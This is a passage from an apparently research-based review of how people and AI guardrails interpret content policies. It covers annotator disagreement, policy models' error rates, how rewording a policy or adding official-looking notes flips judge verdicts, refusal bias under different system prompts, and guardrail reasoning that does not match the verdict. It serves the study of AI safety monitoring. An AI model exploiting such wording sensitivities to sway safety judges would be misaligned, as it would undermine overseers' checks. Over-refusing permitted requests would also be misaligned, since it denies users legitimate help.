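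The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Buyl and colleagues also calculated how often annotators chose the response that a consensus of principles had counted against, which they call arbitrariness:

arbitrariness = pairs where the annotator opposes the consensus / pairs with a consensus where the annotator states a preference

The result was 28.9% for the human annotators of HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF it was 14.4% for general preferences, 14.0% for safety and 20.0% for helpfulness.

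To see how annotators resolved the conflicts, Buyl and colleagues borrowed a method from chess ratings. Each principle c gets a rating w(c), and the difference between two ratings gives the probability that the annotator sides with one principle over the other:

P(c beats d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w(c) − w(d)))

Two principles with equal ratings each win half the time, and a principle that is one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. In HH-RLHF, the highest-rated principles were about rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. Those about helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm. No principle won every time. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was harmful, so the ranking came from them rather than from a written policy.

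Models trained on annotators' choices did not reliably keep the annotators' order of principles. Reward models, which learn to score responses from annotators' preferences, came fairly close. The two that the researchers trained on HH-RLHF reversed 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles, but the two chat models trained with those reward models reversed 44% and 71%. A trained classifier is more like a reward model than a chat model because it learns directly from labels, so it may well copy its annotators' priorities along with their judgements.

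However, "arbitrary" is too strong a word for the 28.9%. The annotators were not working from these 21 principles, and GPT-4o decided what each principle required. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time because it was agreeing with itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such advantage, went against it in 9.3% of cases on the same dataset. A consensus may also rest on a single principle, if the other twenty favour neither option. Some of the 28.9% must be carelessness, but the rest could be reasonable disagreement with GPT-4o or choices made for reasons outside the 21 principles.

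### Three models and one specification

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving its annotators the written policy, OpenAI's Model Spec, a long published document on how the company's models should behave. The annotators were three models from 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the full document, a user's request and an OpenAI model's response, and judged the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%.

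Claude agreed with o3 on 67.52% of the responses and with Gemini on 72.39%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.84%. The average is about 72.3%, but judges who flagged responses at random would also agree quite often. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several annotators, corrects for this chance agreement.

On average, the three models flagged 40% of the responses. Two judges who each flagged 40% at random would both flag 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the responses and both pass 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

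kappa = (0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Researchers usually describe 0.42 as moderate agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when violations are rare. If two judges each flag 5% of messages at random, they agree on 90.5% of them, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.47. A provider that reports 95% agreement on ordinary traffic may therefore have annotators who are little more consistent than these three models.

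Claude flagged more responses than o3, but greater strictness explains only part of their disagreement. If Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged and more, the two would have disagreed on 12.6% of responses, the difference between their rates. They actually disagreed on about 32.5%, which means that Claude alone flagged about 22.5% of all responses and o3 alone flagged about 10%. Changing one model's threshold could not have removed the disagreement, because the models interpreted the document differently.

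In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. The curriculum was acceptable to o3 because nothing in it was false, but Claude flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate as a whole. Another user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini accepted the refusal under a passage that lets the model push back against requests that harm the user's own interests. Claude judged that the model should have helped, since the Model Spec makes an exception for transforming text that the user supplies. The first disagreement is about what "factual" means, and the second is about which of two conflicting rules applies. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute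 most of them to interpretation, not to oversight or error.

These figures don't measure how often the Model Spec is unclear in everyday use. The researchers picked pairs of values, such as task adherence and business optimization, and generated requests that force the model to trade one off against the other. Such requests ought to produce more disagreement than a question about a recipe. Newer models may also read long documents more consistently than the 2025 models did.

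### Why agreement is higher elsewhere

Other recent studies report much better agreement. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail in which one model argues that a response breaks the policy, another defends it and a third decides. To test it, three annotators labelled responses to nine kinds of jailbreak under the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, and their kappa was 0.786. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about two-fifths of these responses were unsafe. If the annotators flagged the same share, chance agreement was about 52%, the same as for Zhang and colleagues' judges, and actual agreement was about 90%.

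In *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in 13 language settings, five language models labelled each case, and ten people per case then judged whether it broke the relevant rule. The paper reports 81.6% agreement, which is the share of individual human labels that matched the models' label. It does not measure how often the people agreed with one another. The share was 72.6% for AI responses that the developers had deliberately placed near the boundary of a rule.

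The difference between these results and the moderate agreement on the Model Spec could come from clearer policies, easier cases or better-trained annotators. BabelSafe has the best evidence on the effect of easier cases, since its annotators did the same task throughout. They matched the label for 88.1% of simple requests that the developers wrote directly from a rule, and for 82.8% of requests disguised in professional or bureaucratic language. Their match rate for borderline responses was 15.5 percentage points lower than for the simple requests. Responses differ from requests in other ways too, but difficulty probably explains much of the drop. Zhao and colleagues also removed the hardest cases before human annotation by keeping only cases where at least four of the five models agreed on the label.

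Labellers may agree on easy cases even without a clear policy. The five models that labelled BeaverTails agreed with one another on 80% to 90% of the responses, although the dataset has no detailed guidelines. Presumably most of the responses were clearly harmful or harmless under any sensible policy.

The policy still seems to matter, though perhaps more for its scope than its precision. BabelSafe's annotators received one rule with each case and had to decide only whether the case broke it, so the rule may have been vague, but they didn't have to reconcile it with others. The judges in Zhang and colleagues' study had to find the relevant passages in a long document and weigh them against each other. For instance, an instruction to "assume best intentions" can conflict with a restriction on dangerous information.

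The evidence on training is weakest, because none of these studies compared trained and untrained annotators on the same cases. BabelSafe's labelling instructions required no prior expertise and gave only two short examples, yet the annotators did fairly well, so training can't be essential for simple questions. Training can also raise agreement in a misleading way. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI once selected labellers partly by how much they agreed with its own researchers. A team chosen this way will have a high kappa, but some of the agreement comes from a shared understanding that isn't in the policy.

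Easy cases and narrow questions are therefore the most likely explanations. To properly tell them apart, researchers would have to give the same annotators the same cases under both a vague policy and a precise one.

### How a disputed case gets its label

Whatever the cause of a disagreement, developers usually need a single label, called the reference label, for each case before they can train or test a guardrail on it. They take a vote, ask an expert or leave the case out, and often combine these methods.

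The number of violations a panel of judges finds depends on how many of them must agree. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests where all five OpenAI models they tested gave a response that broke the Model Spec, which they took as a sign that the document itself might be at fault. Among the requests on which those models disagreed most, 9.7% met this criterion when at least two of the three judges had to flag each response, and 49.4% did when one judge was enough.

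*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate procedure for a Chinese benchmark of 37,660 responses. Three language models label each response as safe, unsafe or disputed. If all three agree, their label stands, and human experts check a random 20% of these cases. If they disagree, a fourth model decides, and the experts check 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the cases where all three labels differ. Three experts label each checked case without seeing one another's answers, discuss any disagreement, and replace the models' label with their own.

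This sensibly concentrates the experts' time on doubtful cases, but they never see 80% of the unanimous ones. If all three models misread the policy in the same way, their error becomes the reference label wherever nobody checks. BabelSafe's borderline responses suggest that this may be a real risk. If each human annotator had the same independent 72.6% chance of matching the models' label on every response, a majority of ten annotators would have matched it on about 89% of the responses. The actual figure was 82.7%, which suggests that the people and the models disagreed systematically on some responses.

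An expert can settle a label even when the policy is unclear. In DICES, the experts marked the changes of subject as safe, but the instructions didn't specify whether they were. The experts were filling a gap in the policy, as Hart thought judges must do in doubtful cases. Unless someone adds their answer to the policy, the next group of annotators will face the same question.

Leaving out disputed cases is the most candid option if the developers say how many there were. Yang and colleagues publish 465 responses labelled "disputed" and exclude them from accuracy scores. These make up only 1.2% of the benchmark, but 365 of them come from two kinds of encoded-text attack. For one of these attacks, the exclusions remove about 14% of the responses, so its accuracy score is less complete than the overall score.

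Excluding borderline cases from a test can raise a guardrail's accuracy score considerably. For example, a guardrail might match the reference label on 98% of 800 clear cases and 60% of 200 borderline ones. Its accuracy would be 90.4% on the full test and 98% if the developers dropped the borderline cases. The same guardrail would score higher because the test would no longer include the cases where the policy's meaning was in doubt.

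Even on a complete test, accuracy only measures agreement with whoever set the reference labels. Suleymanov and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reached 91.9% on their human-labelled test. They attribute this to its instructions following the same MLCommons policy as the annotators. They also list labels in other benchmarks that they consider wrong. One benchmark gives a "safe" label to a response that recommends cinnamon and raw egg for diabetes, which they call unsafe because the MLCommons policy forbids misinformation presented as fact. The advice is certainly bad, but the benchmark's annotators may have been applying a different rule, and a guardrail that followed the MLCommons policy would be marked wrong on this response.

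The same problem makes comparisons with people hard to interpret. BabelSafe's human annotators would average 72.6% accuracy on the borderline responses if they were scored like guardrails. A guardrail that scored 85% would appear to apply the rules better than people do, but it might only be interpreting the rules more like the five models that set the labels.

Developers could reduce these problems by publishing every annotator's vote beside the reference label. Testers could then report accuracy separately for unanimous and divided cases, and check a guardrail's scores more fairly. If six in ten annotators would flag a message, 60% is a reasonable score for it, but a test that uses majority labels treats the message as a definite violation and penalizes the guardrail for any score below 100%.

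## Experiments on models that read the policy at runtime

Annotation studies rarely change the policy, but researchers can reword the policy that a model reads and count how many verdicts change. That count means little if the model can't reliably apply undisputed rules, because a changed verdict might be a mistake rather than a new interpretation of the policy.

### Following clear rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested models on rules that should leave little room for doubt. It used 1,000 generated conversations between a user and a chatbot on ten subjects, including privacy, fraud and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 different rules. The model reads a whole policy and must list every rule that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven. On the strictest score, a list is wrong if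 it omits even one broken rule or includes one that wasn't broken.

The easiest policies have about 16 rules, and the model can check each one separately. Some of these rules are distractors. For example, a conversation may mention location data without breaking the rule against publishing someone's exact coordinates. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing each policy to about 29 rules. In one case, an ordinary rule stops applying when a deadline is close and an editor is applying pressure, but the chatbot must then tell the user to stop compiling data until a lawyer approves. The hardest policies express similar rules through invented concepts, so that the model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

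GPT-5.5 had the best overall result of ten general-purpose models. It produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest.

The model is probably better at reading rules than these scores suggest. Suppose it judges each rule correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent. The chance of a perfect list under K rules is then a^K. At the easiest level, a^16.1 = 0.54, which gives a ≈ 96.2%. At the middle level, a^28.7 = 0.353, which gives a ≈ 96.4%. Longer policies alone could therefore produce the drop in scores between these levels, which Zhang, He and colleagues attribute to exceptions and conditions. Exceptions did become the largest source of errors for most models, so some of the added rules must have been hard and many others easy. The invented concepts made a clearer difference, lowering a to about 94%.

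Some of these errors also make no difference when a guardrail only has to block or allow a conversation. If the conversation breaks six rules and the guardrail detects five, the guardrail still blocks it. The missed rule matters more when the provider has to tell the user what they did wrong.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard did much worse on long policies. The larger version listed the right rules in 38.6% of cases at the easiest level but only 2.0% at the middle level. When the testers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the related rules with it, the middle score rose to 42.3%. The model could therefore apply many of the rules, but not all of them together. A provider could split up its policy in the same way, but it would need about 29 checks per conversation instead of one, and someone would first have to work out which rules affect each other.

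Many of the errors are failures to carry out a rule under any reasonable reading of it. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot endorsed a claim that the chatbot had only reported or even denied. Models also applied exceptions because a single phrase matched, although the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply.

Some of the other errors may be disputes about meaning. Three models set the reference labels by majority vote, and human experts checked only random samples. The experts removed any ambiguous cases they found, but nobody removed them from the rest of the data. In the samples, the experts agreed with the models' labels over 90% of the time. If that figure refers to individual rules, GPT-5.5's estimated error rate of 4% may be no worse than an expert's, but Zhang, He and colleagues did not test people on the same task.

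OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a similar test. Each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. Both slightly outperformed gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, which scored 43.2%. Safety Reasoner, the internal model OpenAI uses for its own products, scored highest, at 52.2%.

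OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies in each test, which makes these scores hard to interpret. By the same arithmetic as before, 46.3% would mean about 77% accuracy per policy if there were three policies and 93% if there were ten. OpenAI also doesn't mention removing ambiguous cases, so some of the misses could be disagreements about what a policy means. Models of this kind can be slow, as well as less accurate than some trained classifiers. OpenAI therefore sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes if the model finds unsafe content.

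### Recognising a missing fact

A clear rule can still leave a case undecided if the model lacks a relevant fact. A photograph of a wound may be acceptable in a medical lesson but not in a feed for children, and the post may not reveal which it is for. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such gaps. It breaks public policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 rules and 92 relations between rules, such as an exception that overrides a ban. It also includes 2,166 image-text pairs about nudity, dangerous behaviour and injuries. Experts judged that 1,248 of them could not be decided without knowing more about the audience or purpose.

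The researchers scored ten models with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100, penalises both missed and false answers, and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Two trained experts did the same tasks on some of the cases.

| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Find which rules a post triggers | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Work out how the rules affect each other | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Recognise whether the case can be decided yet | 64.5 | 88.9 |
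| Decide the case once the context is known | 67.1 | 91.5 |

The experts scored around 90 using the same instructions as the models. This suggests that most of the models' errors came from failing to apply the policies, since vague wording should have caused problems for the experts too.

Giving the models an explicit list of the rules and their relations didn't help much. The biggest improvement in recognising undecidable cases was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 got 3.8 points worse. Asking the models to reason before answering changed little for most of them, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 4.4 points worse.

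Specialized safety training didn't solve the problem either. LLaVAGuard-7B, a small guardrail for images, scored 83.7 on applying rules about what a post depicts, the highest of any model, but only 4.7 on the relations between rules. It had presumably learned what harmful images look like but not how an exception changes the result.

Lu and colleagues suspect that the strongest models force a decision when they should admit that they can't make one. As evidence, they compared the models' answers when given only the text, only the image, or both. On cases where none of these was enough to decide, GPT-5.4 scored 10.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.4%. But they also did badly on cases where each was enough, scoring 16.2% and 8.2%, so eagerness to decide can't be the whole explanation. The models seem to have been poor at judging whether they had enough information, both when they did and when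 they didn't. Newer models may well be better at this, but a guardrail that can only return "safe" or "unsafe" still has no way to report that a fact is missing.

### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studied how models interpret wording by changing only the policy and keeping each case the same. The cases were 500 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks, taken from two public benchmarks. Under the original policy, a judge model (a policy model that grades other models' behaviour) had to answer "unsafe" if the agent did any of six things, including helping with illegal activity, sharing user data without authorisation and taking a consequential action that the user hadn't verified. The judges were four small, cheap models. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 transcripts, and the other three judged between 200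 and 300 each.

Another model rewrote the policy in five ways, three of which were meant to keep its meaning. One of these changed the sentence structure, one replaced words with synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), and one moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: how strongly it forbids something, what it covers, its exceptions, who has to justify themselves, what happens in doubtful cases, and how serious a risk must be. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. About 97% passed the first time, and the researchers regenerated the others until they passed.

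The remaining two rewrites made small substantive changes. One softened "must not" to "should avoid". The other described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour, which can change the favoured verdict when the evidence is incomplete.

Language models sometimes answer the same prompt differently, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Weng and colleagues therefore ran the original policy three times on each case and subtracted this background instability:

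excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that differ between identical reruns

If 9% of verdicts change after a rewrite and 7% change when the policy stays the same, the excess is only 2 percentage points. Subtracting this baseline matters most for GPT-5.4-mini, which would otherwise look like the least stable judge.

In a separate experiment on 200 transcripts, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. Under the strict policy, sharing any user data was classed as unsafe unless the user had explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient policy, it was classed as unsafe only if there was clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient, or significant harm. The judge was also instructed to answer "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy, and to lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

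The table gives results in percentages. The first and last columns are raw rates, and the others are excess flip rates. The bottom row shows a much larger model that the researchers added as a check.

| Judge model | Identical reruns | Equivalent rewrites (pooled) | Exceptions moved | "Must not" softened | Safe behaviour first | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 61.5 |
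| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | −2.5 | 3.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 59.0 |

Three of the four small judges changed significantly more verdicts after equivalent rewrites than on identical reruns. Moving the exceptions had the biggest effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. An editor who gathers a policy's exceptions into one section could therefore unintentionally change what a guardrail blocks. The paper's summary gives 9.1% as the highest excess for an equivalent rewrite, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 10.4% when only the sentence structure changed. The 10.4% figure is less certain because Gemini returned unreadable answers to about a fifth of the equivalent rewrites.

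Some of these rewrites may not have been equivalent. In the paper's example, a rule that an agent "must not share private information without verified authorization" becomes a ban on disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent". Authorisation and consent can differ, because an employer might be able to authorise the release of an employee's records without the employee's consent. Some flips after synonym changes could therefore be sensible responses to a difference that the annotators missed. Flips after an exception was moved are harder to explain this way, because the words that decide the case are still there.

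### Whether judges respond equally to real and empty changes

Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength", but the switch from strict to lenient gives little support for this. It flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, and 397 of the 398 flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. Subtracting the background instability from these rates too leaves roughly 31% to 66%. Each small judge responded at least three times as strongly to this switch as to the equivalent rewrite that affected it most. For GPT-5.4-mini, the ratio was about 20.

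The claim holds up better for small changes. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" and describing safe behaviour first each had about as much effect as the equivalent rewrites. For DeepSeek-V3.2, softening the rule flipped fewer verdicts than running the same policy again. But the annotators found no difference in meaning in 30% of the small changes. Nobody knows how many verdicts should have changed, either. For example, an agent that hands over a customer's bank details is unsafe under "must not" and probably under "should avoid" as well.

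A provider can therefore expect a policy model to respond to a deliberate change of strictness. If the provider edits a single phrase, someone has to read the cases whose verdicts changed, because the number of changes doesn't show whether the model followed the edit's meaning or merely reacted to new words.

One of the benchmarks has two human labels per transcript, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues called a case clear if the two labels matched. On these clear cases, switching between the strict and lenient policies still flipped between 30% and 68% of the small judges' verdicts. The paper treats this result only as a sanity check, but it raises a problem. Either the benchmark's standards were closer together than the two policies, or the judges were using their instructions about doubt in cases where people had little doubt.

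### Flips on clear cases

Rewording a policy without changing its meaning changed verdicts on clear cases as well as ambiguous ones. For GPT-5.4-mini, the excess flip rate after equivalent rewrites was 2.7% on clear cases and 3.8% on ambiguous ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 3.3% and 4.0%, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it was slightly higher on the clear cases. If providers ran every case under several equivalent policies and sent the unstable ones to a person, they would therefore send clear cases as well as ambiguous ones.

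The paper gives more prominence to its finding that 18% to 43% of all flips happened on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. This is a share of flips, not of verdicts, and it depends on how many clear cases the researchers included. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's labelled cases were clear and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so an even spread of flips across cases and rewrites would have put 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% in this group. The actual share was 18%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest share, at 43%, but two-thirds of its labelled cases were clear, so an even spread would have given 40%. These shares also include flips that would have happened on an identical rerun. The excess flip rates of about 3% are a better guide to how often wording changes the verdict on a clear case.

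In one case where DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict, an agent had found health information on a public website and republished it in a blog post. The human labels were "safe" under both the strict and the lenient standard. DeepSeek also answered "safe" in all three runs of the original policy and again after a change of sentence structure, describing the task as harmless paraphrasing for education. After the synonym change, it answered "unsafe" because the source's copyright notice required permission for commercial use. It also answered "unsafe" when the exception for authorised sharing came first.

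Weng and colleagues suggest that the new wording led the model to reason about compliance, and that putting the exception first made it focus on authorisation. This is plausible but hard to confirm from one answer per rewrite. The case may also be less clear than the matching labels imply. The copyright notice was real, and a careful person might also wonder whether publishing the post was a consequential action needing the user's approval. DeepSeek seems to have had two defensible readings, and the wording affected which one it used.

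Another example in the paper shows that a stable verdict can be wrong. An agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, yet the judge labeled the refusal "unsafe" every time under the original policy. When the researchers moved the policy's exceptions, the verdict changed to "safe". They count this as a failure because the move should not have affected the verdict, but the new verdict looks like the right one.

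### A larger judge and other policies

GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, had the most encouraging result. Its excess flip rate after equivalent rewrites was −0.8%, so rewording the policy changed no more verdicts than rerunning the model with the same wording. Its verdicts still changed when the policy switched from strict to lenient, and all 118 flips were in the expected direction.

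Weng and colleagues nevertheless rate this judge as "fragile". They combine their measurements into one score, and GPT-5.6-sol loses points only because 31% of its flips were on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. But if its verdicts flip no more often after rewording than on identical reruns, those flips suggest ordinary randomness and are no evidence of sensitivity to wording. Randomness is still a problem, because a judge whose verdict changes in 6.3% of repeated comparisons will sometimes treat two users differently for the same behaviour. A provider could reduce this by running each case several times and taking the majority verdict, but that would cost more.

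Results from one large model can't establish that size solves the problem. A good result under one policy also doesn't guarantee a good result under another, so a provider would have to run the test on its own rules. When the researchers wrote a second policy with a different structure, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess flip rate of the four small judges to the largest, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.5%.

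Text that isn't part of any rule can also change verdicts. Adding version numbers and review notes to the policy flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of the small judges' verdicts, before any correction for background instability. Of the 43 flips, 35 were from "safe" to "unsafe". The researchers think official-looking notes may make a policy seem stricter.

These percentages don't transfer directly to a deployed guardrail. The judges read complete transcripts of agents from benchmarks, whereas a guardrail often checks a single message from a live user. About two-thirds of the transcripts were unsafe according to the benchmarks' labels, and the researchers deliberately included far more ambiguous cases than the benchmark normally contains. Most live traffic isn't near the boundary of any rule, so the share of verdicts that depends on wording should be lower. But the policy had only six criteria, while a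 set of operational rules can run to hundreds of lines. Longer policies contain more exceptions to misplace, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment at that length.

### Clearer instructions and readiness to refuse

When its instructions change, a model could get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it could refuse more of both. Weng and colleagues didn't measure this, but Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) did in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, although they studied assistants that answer users themselves, not separate guardrails. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for a model. The prompts came in eight types, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each type had a vague version,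 an explicit version and a version that added what to do when unsure.

The analysis borrows a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Two numbers then describe the model:

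discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means it refuses both kinds more readily.

Clearer prompts mainly lowered the criterion, which averaged 0.506 with vague prompts, 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with instructions for uncertain cases. Discrimination barely changed, averaging 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, and the differences were not statistically significant. These averages imply that going from vague prompts to ones with instructions for uncertain cases would raise a typical model's refusal rate from about 75% to 80% on unsafe requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% on safe ones.

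The type of prompt had a similar effect. Every model refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering. Discrimination varied a little between prompt types, in different directions for different models, but it depended far more on the choice of model than on anything in the prompt.

For policy writers, this means a clearer instruction may work like a lower threshold. The similarity is obvious in the last version of the prompts, where an instruction such as "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default" settles doubtful cases without explaining them. The strict policy in Weng and colleagues' experiment contained the same kind of instruction, which may be why replacing it had such a large and one-sided effect.

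The result leaves open whether clarifying a rule helps. The prompts set general priorities, but they didn't define a disputed term, add an exemption (for reclaimed slurs, for instance), or tell the model which method of interpretation to use. The labels for safe and unsafe requests also stayed the same throughout, so a model couldn't score higher by following a more precise definition.

The measurements also have weaknesses. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten openly available models on 850 requests each, but tested the three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 each. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did the first round of sorting responses into refusals and other behaviour. When one person checked 105 responses from the advanced models, the final labels matched the person's in 72 cases. Most mismatches involved partial help, which counts as not refusing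 in the main analysis, so they may not have affected its results much.

### Whether a model's reasons explain its verdict

A policy model's written reasoning may not show how the policy was applied in its verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasoning and the verdict don't always match. It calls the mismatch under-enforcement when the reasoning identifies a request as harmful but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement when the reasoning supports allowing the request but the verdict is "unsafe".

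Suppose a user asks for a former partner's new address and mentions wanting to frighten them. If the guardrail identifies the threat but still answers "safe", it interpreted the policy correctly and failed afterwards. A provider that looked only at the wrong verdict might rewrite the rule, but that would not help.

To reduce such mismatches, Wang and colleagues had a larger model write reasons for thousands of labelled examples. They trained a smaller guardrail on the examples whose reasons applied the policy correctly and led to the verdict. They then adjusted the guardrail's internal activity so that the parts involved in reasoning and in deciding stayed linked, as they were in the most consistent examples. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the consistency score for harmful prompts rose from 8.02 to 9.39, and accuracy, measured by F1, rose from 69.9% to 81.6%. Most of the accuracy gain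 came from training on the examples, which alone raised F1 to 81.1%.

Consistency alone doesn't show that the reasons produced the verdict. The larger model was given the correct verdict before it wrote its reasons, so a guardrail trained on its examples could learn to write convincing justifications without relying on them to reach a verdict. Higher consistency also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. A rival training method in the same paper scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but slightly lower on accuracy. Because other models assigned the consistency scores, any blind spots they share with the guardrail would go unnoticed.

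OpenAI similarly warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. This can happen because the company did not train the reasoning directly, so that it could see how the model reasons about a policy.

In the copyright case, each of DeepSeek's explanations fits its verdict and would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw it alone. But the two explanations concern the same blog post, under policies that three annotators considered equivalent, and one describes harmless paraphrasing while the other describes unauthorised publication. A reviewer who read only the second might conclude that the policy forbids republishing copyrighted text. The deletion test that Li and colleagues used would help to show whether the verdict depends on that rule.

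## Experiments in reducing disagreement: reading instructions, rewritten rules and precedents

If a policy has two defensible readings, a provider can try to get every judge to use the same one by telling the judges how to read, rewriting the rule, or making new decisions follow old ones. He et al. tried reading instructions and rewritten rules on language models, and a team at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu tried precedents.

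### Measuring disagreement

To find out whether a remedy works, researchers need a number for how much a group of judges disagrees. He and colleagues imagine a set of "reasonable interpreters", whose readings must rely on the rule's text, have some legal or practical support, and be free of contradictions. Each interpreter says whether a conversation complies with the rule. If P(y) is the share of interpreters who give verdict y, their disagreement about conversation s under ruleset C is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

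D_C(s) = −Σ P(y) × log₂ P(y)

The sum covers each possible verdict, here yes and no, and the unit is the bit. Five judges can produce three values:

| Split | Calculation | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | −1 × log₂ 1 | 0 |
| 4–1 | −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | −0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 | 0.97 |

The first dissenter adds far more entropy than the second. If five judges split 4–1 on half of all conversations and agree on the rest, their average entropy is 0.36 bits, which may sound high even though 90% of individual verdicts match the majority.

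He et al. use entropy to approximate how ambiguous a rule is. But entropy also rises when a judge makes a mistake, so it has the same weakness as the agreement scores in annotation studies. It is also zero whenever the judges agree, even if they are all wrong.

### Where five models disagreed

The judges were five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 56 rules adapted from Claude's 2023 constitution, a list of general principles for training the model. That constitution is much vaguer than the ones Anthropic now writes for its classifiers. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT.

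For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges split on 94% of conversations when the rule was to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection from discrimination. They split on 86% when a response had to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Rules about torture and freedom of thought led to much less disagreement, but the judges still split on 24% and 21% of conversations, respectively.

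These figures probably exaggerate how much the judges disagreed about what the rules mean. Each principle in the original constitution was a guide to choosing the better of two responses. He and colleagues turned it into a requirement for a single response and let the judges answer only yes or no, so they couldn't say that a rule didn't apply. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets one. One judge may say that the answer fails to recognise a right to equality because it never mentions equality, while another may say that it complies because nothing in it conflicts with equality. They could have identical views about equality and differ only over how to treat an irrelevant rule. This kind of disagreement should be rarer with guardrails, because most of their rules are bans, and a spreadsheet formula clearly doesn't break a ban on harassment.

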